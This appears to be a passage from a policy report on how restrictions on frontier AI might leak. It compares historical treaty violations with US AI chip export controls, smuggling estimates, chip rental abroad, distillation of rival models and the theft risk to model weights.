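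Exposure changed much less than in the nuclear case. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992, and Russia agreed to exchange visits with Britain and the United States, but the visits broke down within a few years. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol. The convention still has no formal verification system, according to the encyclopedia article *Biological Weapons Convention*. One likely reason is that the IAEA already had inspectors, budgets and some unused legal powers in 1991, while the convention had no inspectorate to strengthen.

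### The return of a banned gas

CFC-11, a gas once widely used to make insulating foam, destroys ozone. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, all countries had to end reported production by 2010. The amount in the atmosphere should then have fallen steadily, but the decline slowed. In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, since 2012. The uncertainty was large, at 5,000 tonnes either way, but too small to account for the rise.

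A year later, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) traced much of the increase to eastern China in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan had recorded spikes in CFC-11 when polluted air passed over, and the spikes grew after 2012. The team used weather data to simulate where the air had come from (Dialogue Earth, *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*). Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. That accounted for 40–60% of the global rise (Science News, *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*). Many parts of the world have no stations that could have detected the rest.

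Atmospheric measurements could identify the region the CFC-11 was coming from, but not the factories. After the 2018 paper, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, sent investigators to China and found that many foam makers were using CFC-11 illegally, as it recounts in *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*. Chinese authorities had closed some illegal plants by the time the 2019 study appeared, according to The Conversation (2019).

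Global CFC-11 emissions fell by about a quarter between 2018 and 2019, to roughly their level before the rise. Emissions from eastern China also returned to their earlier level that year, according to *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* (2021). However, foam and other products now hold an extra 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes of the gas, which will leak out slowly.

### The first gene-edited babies

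Chinese guidelines from 2003 prohibited using a genetically altered embryo to start a pregnancy, but did not make it a specific crime. In 2017, He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, began recruiting couples to do this. The fathers had HIV, and he tried to disable a gene that the virus uses to enter cells. Twin girls were born in autumn 2018 with genetic changes they could pass on to their children.

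On November 25, 2018, MIT Technology Review revealed the project after its reporter found documents in a Chinese register of clinical trials. The scientist, who had been preparing his own announcement, confirmed the births in online videos and, three days later, defended the work at a conference in Hong Kong. The project had lasted about 20 months. Several American scientists had known of his plans or of the pregnancy, and some had urged him to stop, but none had gone public.

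In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. China added the implantation of edited embryos to its criminal code in 2021, and the World Health Organization published recommendations for oversight that year, including ways for people to report suspected abuses. There is still no binding global treaty. The punishment could deter others, but it came after three gene-edited children had been born.

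### Where AI fits

The table compares the four cases on features that could make a restriction easier or harder to enforce.

| | Iraq | Soviet Union | CFC-11 | Gene editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are the inputs scarce? | Yes, weapons-grade material | No | No | No |
| Is the work visible? | Large plants of unclear purpose | Barely, from outside | Yes, in the air | No |
| How many people must know? | About 27,000 | Staff at more than 50 sites | Workers at many plants | A small team |
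| What does cheating gain? | A nuclear deterrent | A secret arsenal | Lower costs | Scientific fame |
| Is there a substitute? | Alliances, civil nuclear power | Other weapons | Legal foaming agents | Other ways to prevent HIV infection |
| Time before exposure | Nearly 10 years | 17 years | Over 5 years | About 20 months |

These times may be too optimistic as a guide, because the table includes only violations that were discovered. Even so, the number of people involved was clearly a poor predictor of early exposure, since the two largest projects stayed hidden longest.

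Baker draws lessons for AI rules that limit training on large numbers of specialized chips. He did most of the research as a contractor for OpenAI's policy team. He concludes that, with enough preparation, the main foreseeable problems of verification would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have already managed.

The best support for that view is the scarcity of advanced AI chips. Very few companies make them, whereas uranium and the equipment to process it come from many places. In this respect, AI could be easier to control than any of the four technologies, provided authorities can track new chips from the factory. The pessimistic answer is that companies have already bought vast numbers of chips for lawful purposes and that, unlike a kilogram of uranium, each chip can do more every year as algorithms improve.

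A large data center is visible because it needs a big building and a great deal of electricity, but a small one might not stand out. Even a large site can be misidentified, as when analysts, before the inspections, mistook the Iraqi plant with the oversized power supply for a different kind of facility. Uranium enrichment also scatters particles that inspectors can collect with a cloth, but Baker finds no obvious equivalent for AI. Outsiders therefore cannot detect a training run the way they detected CFC-11, by measuring the air in another country. Baker proposes building the evidence into the chips, for example as a record of their activity that would show any tampering.

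Few researchers can advance frontier AI, and they know one another, publish, and change employers, so others might notice if a group of them disappeared into a secret project. But the Soviet and Iraqi governments kept far larger workforces quiet, and a project that used AI for much of its research would need fewer people. The gene-editing case shows that people who know about such work also need somewhere to report it and some confidence that reporting it will help them.

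The gain from cheating could be larger for AI than in any of these cases if a government believes that the first superintelligence would give it a lasting advantage over every rival. The government would also benefit along the way, because AI models short of superintelligence can already do valuable work, whereas Iraq spent ten years and billions of dollars without getting a usable weapon. But a government that expects to lose control of a superintelligence gains nothing by building it first. This fear could deter cheating more than any inspection, but only among governments that share it, and those that don't are the most likely to cheat.

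Existing models and specialized systems could provide many of the benefits people want from AI, including in medicine and science, which would make a ban on more dangerous systems easier to accept. But if general systems outperform every permitted alternative, the temptation to break the ban will grow as the gap widens. Foam makers broke the CFC-11 ban even though legal alternatives existed, and the gene-editing experiment went ahead although doctors could already prevent fathers from passing on HIV. Substitutes reduce the number of people with a reason to cheat, but a single violator may be enough to defeat a ban on dangerous AI.

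Inspectors would probably also have less time to detect violations in AI development. The IAEA generally inspects nuclear material every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly someone could turn it into a weapon. By the same reasoning, the MIRI agreement would require almost continuous monitoring of large data centers, since one could reach the training limit within days. A covert project would first have to gather the chips, which would give investigators more time, but probably not the ten years that Iraq's program lasted.

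Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. The IAEA's verification budget was about $150 million in 2022, and Baker roughly estimates that inspecting AI data centers would cost about the same or less, assuming that ordinary consumer chips can't be used to get around the rules. Protecting secrets is harder, because inspectors would be near companies' most valuable software. Baker is somewhat encouraged that the United States and Russia let each other's inspectors count warheads under soft covers that hid the design. AI inspectors would need a similar method for software, and he lists developing one as the first of two necessary preparations.

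The second is to set up a limited inspection system early and strengthen it later. Every strong nuclear inspection system grew out of a weaker one, and the IAEA made its largest improvement after it had failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons program. The IAEA could recover from that failure because Iraq had not yet built a bomb. With AI, the first failure might allow someone to finish building a superintelligence. Baker also found that the IAEA could adopt some changes by majority vote, while those that each country had to ratify took years longer and still do not apply everywhere. An AI agreement that relies on gradual improvement would therefore need to give its inspectors, from the start, the power to widen their own searches.

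## How well have controls on AI chips held?

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. These controls are the best real-world evidence on leakage in AI, because a powerful government has tried for four years to keep chips from particular developers, and outsiders can estimate how many got through. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the controls as an effort to limit the computing power available to Chinese companies, as part of a larger contest between the two countries. They are not a slowdown, since American developers are still building as fast as they can and the Chinese companies never agreed to a restriction.

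Whether chip controls have succeeded depends on their aim. A country that wants to stay ahead can tolerate some smuggling as long as its rival has far fewer chips. An agreement that forbids training runs above a fixed size can tolerate less, because a tiny fraction of the world's chips may be enough for one forbidden run.

### Four years of changing rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers the controls. Anyone exporting a controlled chip to China needs a license from BIS, which for most of this period started from a presumption that it would refuse. The main steps were:

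- October 2022: The first rule covered advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).
- October and November 2023: BIS tightened the limits and required licenses for companies with headquarters in China, even when they operate elsewhere.
- December 2024: BIS added controls on more chipmaking equipment and on high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in order to move data quickly.
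- January to May 2025: The outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce it.
- April to July 2025: The Commerce Department required a license for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits, and then lifted the restriction. China went on to restrict H20 imports itself.
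- November 2025: BIS (2025) suspended, for at least a year, a rule that had extended some of its restrictions to the affiliates of blacklisted companies.
- December 2025 and January 2026: The administration decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200, the most powerful AI chip it had ever approved for China, as McGuire, in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, points out. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for certain chips.
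- November 2026: BIS restricted remote use of chips in overseas data centers.

Under the January 2026 policy, a company may ship to China and Macau no more than half as many units of a chip as it ships to US customers, according to the Federal Register. The Chinese buyer must also screen its own customers to keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely. In early December 2026, Congress was considering stricter controls in its annual defense bill, as The Washington Sun reported in *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*.

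Washington has thus tightened some controls while loosening others, sometimes within a few months. Nobody has observed what a steady restriction would have done.

### How many chips smugglers moved

The most thorough estimate comes from *Diversion and resale* (Juniewicz, 2026), a report by the research group Epoch AI. It estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of all the AI compute in China and 3% of the world's, or roughly as much as xAI, a leading American laboratory, had at the time. At the top of the range, smugglers would have supplied most of China's AI compute.

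Juniewicz reached this figure using two methods. The first starts with chips leaving legitimate supply chains. Allegations in indictments and investigative journalism from 2024 and 2025 add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Juniewicz reduces this total to allow for false claims and for chips that never reached China, then increases it to allow for undetected smuggling. The second method multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024, Juniewicz assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips. The first method gives a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second about 700,000.

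The first calculation depends heavily on the share of smuggling that authorities and reporters detect. If 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China and they were a quarter of all those smuggled, which is Juniewicz's median assumption, the total would be 600,000. At a detection rate of 80% it would be below 190,000, and at 10% it would be 1.5 million. The 25% assumption draws on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud because there is no direct measurement.

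Two earlier estimates give similar results. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled to China in 2024 (summarized in CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China*, 2025). The newsletter ChinaTalk later extended their figures to 2025. The table shows each estimate's median and 90% range, taken from Juniewicz's comparison.

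| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS, number of chips | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | No estimate |
| ChinaTalk, number of chips | No separate estimate | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) |
| Juniewicz, number of chips | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| CNAS, H100-equivalents | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | No estimate |
| ChinaTalk, H100-equivalents | No separate estimate | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
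| Juniewicz, H100-equivalents | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Juniewicz took much of the market calculation from CNAS. The underlying observations are also sparse. Grunewald and Fist found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but CNAS (2025) itself calls these data patchy and likely unreliable.

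Customs records provide a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Two countries' trade statistics can disagree for innocent reasons, so the gap doesn't prove smuggling, but it suggests the order of magnitude is right.

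Juniewicz estimates that smuggled computing power tripled between 2024 and 2025, although the number of smuggled chips rose by only about two-thirds. The rest of the growth came from smugglers switching to newer, faster chips. A control based on the number of chips would miss much of this increase.

Smuggling also seems to change quickly when the rules change. During the roughly three months in 2025 when exporting the H20 to China required a license, more than $1 billion worth of AI chips entered the country illegally, according to Financial Times reporting that Juniewicz cites. Gray-market demand appeared to fall once the United States lifted the restriction. Smuggled chips can cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, so the controls act partly as a heavy tax on computing power. A company short of money may buy less, but a government that expects a decisive advantage from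 AI would probably pay the higher price.

For a restricted track, the absolute number of smuggled chips matters more than their share of the world's stock. A single system of 660,000 H100-equivalents running at full rated speed would take about 18 days to perform 10^27 FLOP, the level above which the two loosest of the four proposals compared earlier would ban training. In practice, the smuggled chips are scattered among many owners. But 1,000 H100s would be enough to break the strictest proposal's limit, and several of the known cases each involved more than that.

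### Cases and penalties

Two companies account for almost 90% of the computing power in the allegations that Juniewicz collected. The larger case concerns Supermicro, an American server maker. Federal prosecutors charged several of its employees with diverting Nvidia chips worth $2.5 billion to an intermediary that was sending them on to China, and the authorities arrested an executive. The indictment alleges that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025, and that most of the servers the intermediary ordered at the defendants' direction ended up there. Juniewicz assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth of chips reached China.

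The other large case involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. According to press reports that Juniewicz quotes, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and late 2025, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 would amount to 111,000 H100-equivalents, but how many went to China, if any, is uncertain. The US Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls.

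Smaller cases have gone further in court. In one, against a company called Hao Global, a plea deal indicates that 1,776 H100s reached China. That is far fewer than Supermicro's alleged 141,000 H100-equivalents, but it would be enough to exceed the limits in several proposed treaties.

The Megaspeed case also shows how slowly enforcement can work. The American investigation began in 2024. American officials and local police carried out an in-person check in Singapore in June 2025, according to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026), and Nvidia stopped selling to the company that month. The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department did not add Megaspeed to its trade blacklist, the Entity List, until November 23, 2026. That was 17 months after Nvidia stopped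 selling to it. The listing also covered six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand linked to Megaspeed. It followed public complaints from members of Congress and from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who asked whether Nvidia had known its customer.

Two years is a long time when the leading countries are six months apart. An investigation that begins after the chips have left can lead to penalties for the sellers and deter others, but it rarely recovers the chips.

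The delay was also political. Before the Megaspeed decision, the Commerce Department had not added anyone to the Entity List since October 2025. It held back listings for more than 100 companies that officials had flagged as security risks, including the Chinese developer DeepSeek, because the administration wanted to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. An agreement to slow AI would face the same problem if each government decided for itself when to penalize another member's companies, because a government might delay penalties to protect other interests, such as a trade negotiation.

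In one respect, the American experience may be too pessimistic a guide, because the 25% detection rate comes from a system in which only the exporting side is trying to stop the trade. Selling these chips is legal inside China, so dealers can advertise them openly and Chinese police have no reason to intervene. If China had joined an agreement and wanted it to work, its authorities would be looking for the chips too.

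### How renting chips abroad escaped the controls

A developer can train a model on chips in another country by renting computing power from a data center there and sending its data over the internet. The export controls applied when a chip changed owners or moved to another country. Renting involved neither, so Chinese companies could generally use American chips abroad without breaking the rules, provided they avoided prohibited uses and were not on a sanctions list.

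Nobody has a reliable figure for how much computing capacity Chinese companies rented. The essay *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that companies sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide between 2022 and the end of 2025, about 9 million of which were available to rent. The 9 million is only a ceiling on Chinese rentals, because most of the customers were not Chinese. But if Chinese companies had rented even a tenth of that capacity, they would have gained the use of 900,000 H100-equivalents, more than the central estimate for smuggling.

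ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how Chinese companies use this computing power unless cloud firms have to identify their customers. A restricted track therefore cannot rely on rules about where chips are to control who uses them.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on May 31, confirmed that a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary needs a license for advanced chips, just as its parent does. This covered chips that Chinese companies bought for their own sites abroad. Existing data centers could keep using their chips, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), and Chinese customers could still rent chips from owners based outside China.

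### The remote access rule of November 2026

The second step took effect on November 19. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to supply advanced chips to an overseas data center that provides large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Exporters, data centers and foreign chip factories must investigate who owns and controls their customers. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops and social media companies use, because BIS does not think they pose the same threat.

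The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. At full speed, these would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 15 days and match the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1 in about two months, but a run of 10^27 FLOP would take them more than 40 years. The threshold is low enough to hinder frontier training, as BIS wants, but too high for an agreement like MIRI's, which is meant to stop runs a thousand times smaller.

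A separate provision requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. The requirement does not apply to companies headquartered in the United States if the exporter files certain reports, so American cloud providers can keep building there. The Commerce Department can add more countries, and it threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, tighter licensing and other penalties. A coalition would need similar pressure on outsiders to stop development from relocating, although here a single government applies it for its own ends.

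The threshold applies to a single data center or to a group of "linked" ones that share resources and balance their workloads as a unified whole. Morrison Foerster identifies the method of adding linked data centers together as a key issue for the industry. That question is still unsettled, and much depends on how strictly BIS interprets it. The license requirement covers only transactions where the supplier knows of the prohibited use, but it extends to chips already abroad when their owner transfers them or changes their use.

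Data centers that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". This threat works on companies that want to buy more chips, as most growing cloud providers do. A provider that doesn't want more would lose less by ignoring the rule. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027 and may still revise the details.

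Criticism so far has focused on how the rule was written and how it treats past conduct. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, had never seen this happen before. BIS therefore has to interpret and enforce technical provisions that other agencies drafted. Morrison Foerster objects that the rule makes "contestable assertions" about whether earlier arrangements with Chinese customers were legal. Companies that relied on the old understanding may challenge those assertions.

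The rule also removes most of the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule, including its export classification for AI model weights. American controls now cover more of the ways to use a chip, but they no longer list model weights as a controlled item.

### Can Chinese chips replace the missing ones?

Restricting chip exports works less well if the target country can make its own chips. To prevent this, the United States has also controlled exports of chipmaking equipment since 2022 and memory since 2024. The November 2026 rule also makes it harder for Chinese companies to have advanced chip designs manufactured in third countries.

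Juniewicz's figures imply a rough upper limit on how much AI compute Chinese factories have produced. By the end of 2025, China had legally imported or domestically produced about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. About 220,000 of these were H20 imports, so domestic production cannot have contributed much more than a million. It probably contributed less, because China also legally imported other chips. A million H100-equivalents would be slightly more than half of the AI compute in China, including smuggled chips, and about 5% of the 20 million sold worldwide since 2022.

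The quality of Chinese chips is a further obstacle. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* finds that Chinese hardware is catching up with Western hardware in its specifications, but export controls on chipmaking equipment make it more expensive to produce chips in the huge numbers that frontier AI requires, and the software for programming Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years, and to accept the extra cost of domestic ones when they have to. McGuire goes further and argues that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, cannot catch up with Nvidia and that the United States should keep its controls.

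Buyers pay up to double for smuggled Nvidia chips that come with no warranty, which suggests that domestic chips don't serve them as well.

### Did the controls slow Chinese developers?

The controls have almost certainly limited how much computing power China has. At the end of 2025, China had less than 2 million H100-equivalents, including smuggled, imported and domestic chips, which was under a tenth of the world's total. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, the American company Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's AI chips, according to Epoch AI.

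Smuggling undid part of this effect, but how much depends on how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without any controls. If they would have acquired 4 million H100-equivalents, a fifth of world sales, then they fell 2.8 million short, because legal imports and domestic production gave them only 1.2 million. Smuggling would have filled just under a quarter of that shortfall, or between 10% and 57% across Juniewicz's range. The central figure is near the top of the usual estimates for carbon leakage, and including rented chips could easily double it.

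Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas chips, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If that is right, Moonshot has depended on renting chips overseas, and ending that access would slow it far more than the earlier controls did. But this is a forecast by a company with an interest in the outcome, and doubling the time between releases would not necessarily halve its rate of progress.

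The controls seem to have reduced China's AI capability much less than its supply of chips. Three years after they began, Scher and colleagues estimated that the nearest Chinese company was only about six months behind the American frontier. Without the controls, the lag might have been shorter or absent. But China stayed close behind with less than a tenth of the world's AI compute, partly because a single developer needs only a fraction of a country's chips, and partly because a developer that is behind can learn from what the leader has already done. Scarcity also gives developers a strong reason to find methods that need less compute, though they would want cheaper training anyway.

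Whether the controls backfired by creating a Chinese chip industry is harder to settle. The chip controls gave domestic chipmakers customers who could not freely buy from Nvidia. But the equipment controls limited what those chipmakers could produce, and China had reasons to want its own industry before 2022, especially after the United States blacklisted Huawei in 2019. Beijing's decision to restrict H20 imports suggests that it will accept a shortage now to depend less on American suppliers later.

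That choice matters more the longer a restriction lasts. During a pause of a year or two, the weakness of Chinese chips would probably hold back even determined outsiders. A halt of several decades, such as Scher and colleagues have in mind, would give any large country outside the agreement time to build its own chip factories.

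## What can outsiders take from the developers who are restricted?

An unrestricted actor can gain from leading developers' work by reading their papers and hiring their staff, downloading model weights they release, training on the answers of models they sell access to, or stealing weights they keep secret.

| Channel | What the outsider gets | What it must still supply | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|
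| Published research and moving staff | Methods and know-how | Chips, data and a full training run | Secrecy rules, trade secret law |
| Open-weight models | A complete working model | Chips to run or adapt it | A decision not to release |
| Distillation | Examples of a stronger model's work | A capable model of its own, and chips to train it | Customer checks, limits on use |
| Theft of weights | A complete model, possibly the strongest | Chips to run it | Physical and computer security |

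### Research and staff

Know-how is the hardest of these to protect. A company can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but its methods exist in code, documents, messages and people's memories, and a short conversation may be enough to pass one on. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), from the American research institute RAND, identifies 44 ways of obtaining such knowledge and proposes five levels of protection. RAND still thinks that companies can reduce the risk substantially, and that most frontier developers may already take the measures the lower levels require.

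Courts can punish an employee who copies files. In 2024, US prosecutors charged a Google engineer with taking AI trade secrets, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Courts can do much less about what a researcher remembers.

Stricter staff screening could backfire. By some measures, nearly half of top-tier AI researchers originally come from China, and a government background check can take months or years, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). A restricted project that turned away many of these researchers might supply its unrestricted rivals with the talent they lack.

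Some proposals would restrict research itself, since anyone can use a published method. But a developer who uses one still needs chips and data for a training run, so know-how helps a well-equipped rival far more than a poorly equipped one.

### Why nobody can recall released weights

Outsiders who download an open-weight model get a finished product. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. The average gap is 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier measured a lag of three months.

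How far open models lag behind closed ones varies with the ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026, and about seven months for a test of visual reasoning in September. The UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, or train on them by accident, so the longer figure may be more accurate. Closed developers may also have stronger models that no outsider has tested. Four months is therefore probably a low estimate, but all of these estimates are under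 a year.

Each download of an open-weight model is a complete copy that runs on its owner's machines without contacting the developer. If the developer deletes the original, the copies still work, and their owners can pass them on or remove the safeguards. In June 2026 Anthropic was able to switch off its strongest models for every customer because customers reached them over the internet and never had the weights. Moonshot could not do that with Kimi K3, an open-weight model it released in July. A government could forbid companies from hosting such a model, which would reduce its use but leave private copies in place.

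A ban on releasing weights can thus affect only future models. It would also have to cover Chinese developers, who make several of the strongest open-weight models. If only American companies kept their weights closed, outsiders could still download Moonshot's Kimi and Z.AI's GLM.

### Training on a rival's answers

Distillation can copy some, but not all, of a model's abilities without access to its weights. A developer gives a strong model many questions or tasks and trains its own model on the results. In 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used them to improve a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Reuters found this case while reviewing more than 300 Chinese documents, and AsiaOne carried the report as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).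 The technique is legal and common, and companies routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models.

The dispute is about companies that distill a rival's model when the rival's terms of use forbid it. OpenAI began raising concerns privately soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. The Taipei Times (2026) reported that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories in a February 2026 memo to a House committee.

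Later that month, Anthropic published *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which attributed more than 13 million exchanges with its Claude models to the Chinese developer MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in all. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that in June Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign, with 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts in just over six weeks. Mahmood told a House committee in April that Google and xAI had made similar accusations. These counts are a poor guide to what each company gained. Even 150,000 exchanges could be valuable, since the Shanghai researchers used only 5,000 answers.

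The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had issued no official statement by the day after Anthropic's announcement, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Alleges 'Industrial-Scale Distillation Attacks' On Claude By Chinese AI Companies* (2026), and Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters. In July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry replied in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) that such accusations lacked evidence and applied a double standard, because many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It also pointed to the very short interval between American and Chinese releases, apparently to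 suggest that there had been no time to copy. That argument is weak if, as Anthropic says, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

The US government has mostly responded with warnings. In April, Kratsios sent federal agencies a memo accusing groups based mainly in China of "industrial-scale" copying, and the government planned to share intelligence about it. In June, export controls still did not cover large-scale distillation (Osmonbekov, 2026), and the administration was holding off on blacklisting DeepSeek. In July, American officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators, who said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments.

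On September 8 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named six companies: the four that Anthropic had accused, plus StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. They thought the Chinese government probably knew of the campaigns but did not allege that it directed them. None of the six companies replied to requests for comment. China's Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on them, according to Chen and Li's (2026) *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* in the state-run Global Times.

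Large-scale distillation has very probably taken place, given how many American companies and agencies describe it, but its importance is less certain. A US official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Since then, tighter defenses at OpenAI and Anthropic have helped delay new Chinese models, including Z.AI's GLM-5.5, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). But the new American rule on renting chips abroad took effect the same month, so their effects are hard to separate.

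The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too heavily on distillation leaves developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. If they are right, a follower that distills would probably slow down once it caught up with a paused leader.

### Stealing the weights

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the whole model at once, with no lag behind its developer, even if the developer considers it too dangerous to sell. The weights of a large model can fill terabytes, but anyone with unrestricted access can copy them easily. Theft would remain a danger throughout a pause in development, because companies would still have to guard the last models they trained.

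The usual yardstick for this protection comes from Nevo, Karpur and colleagues (2024), in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*. They examined 38 kinds of attack and defined five security levels by the strongest attacker that each should stop:

- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professional criminals looking for easy targets.
- SL3: cybercrime syndicates and disloyal insiders.
- SL4: routine operations by the most capable state hackers.
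- SL5: the same states' top-priority operations, with years of preparation and very large resources.

Companies do not publish their security levels, so outsiders must estimate them. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier developers broadly at SL3. In the talk *Security*, the security researcher Lisa Thiergart thought most were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. By either estimate, the weights are poorly protected against a major government determined to steal them, which is the most serious theft risk for a restricted track.

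SL5 would take years to reach, because companies would have to plan buildings and order hardware long in advance. Sella Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, told AI Frontiers that SL5's strictest rules would affect only the small groups who work directly with the full weights. He also said that companies have no reliable way to prevent anyone from extracting the weights of an AI system connected to the internet. A company could keep its most dangerous models offline, but it would lose the income from selling access to them.

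### What access controls cost

Better security for model weights burdens outsiders the least, because customers and independent researchers can keep using a model they cannot copy. Most of the burden falls on the company, because its work slows down and some staff would rather work somewhere less restrictive.

Customer identity checks are less effective and affect more people. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, yet it found tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts. It has since tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startups. These groups include many of the people who test models independently or might one day compete with Anthropic.

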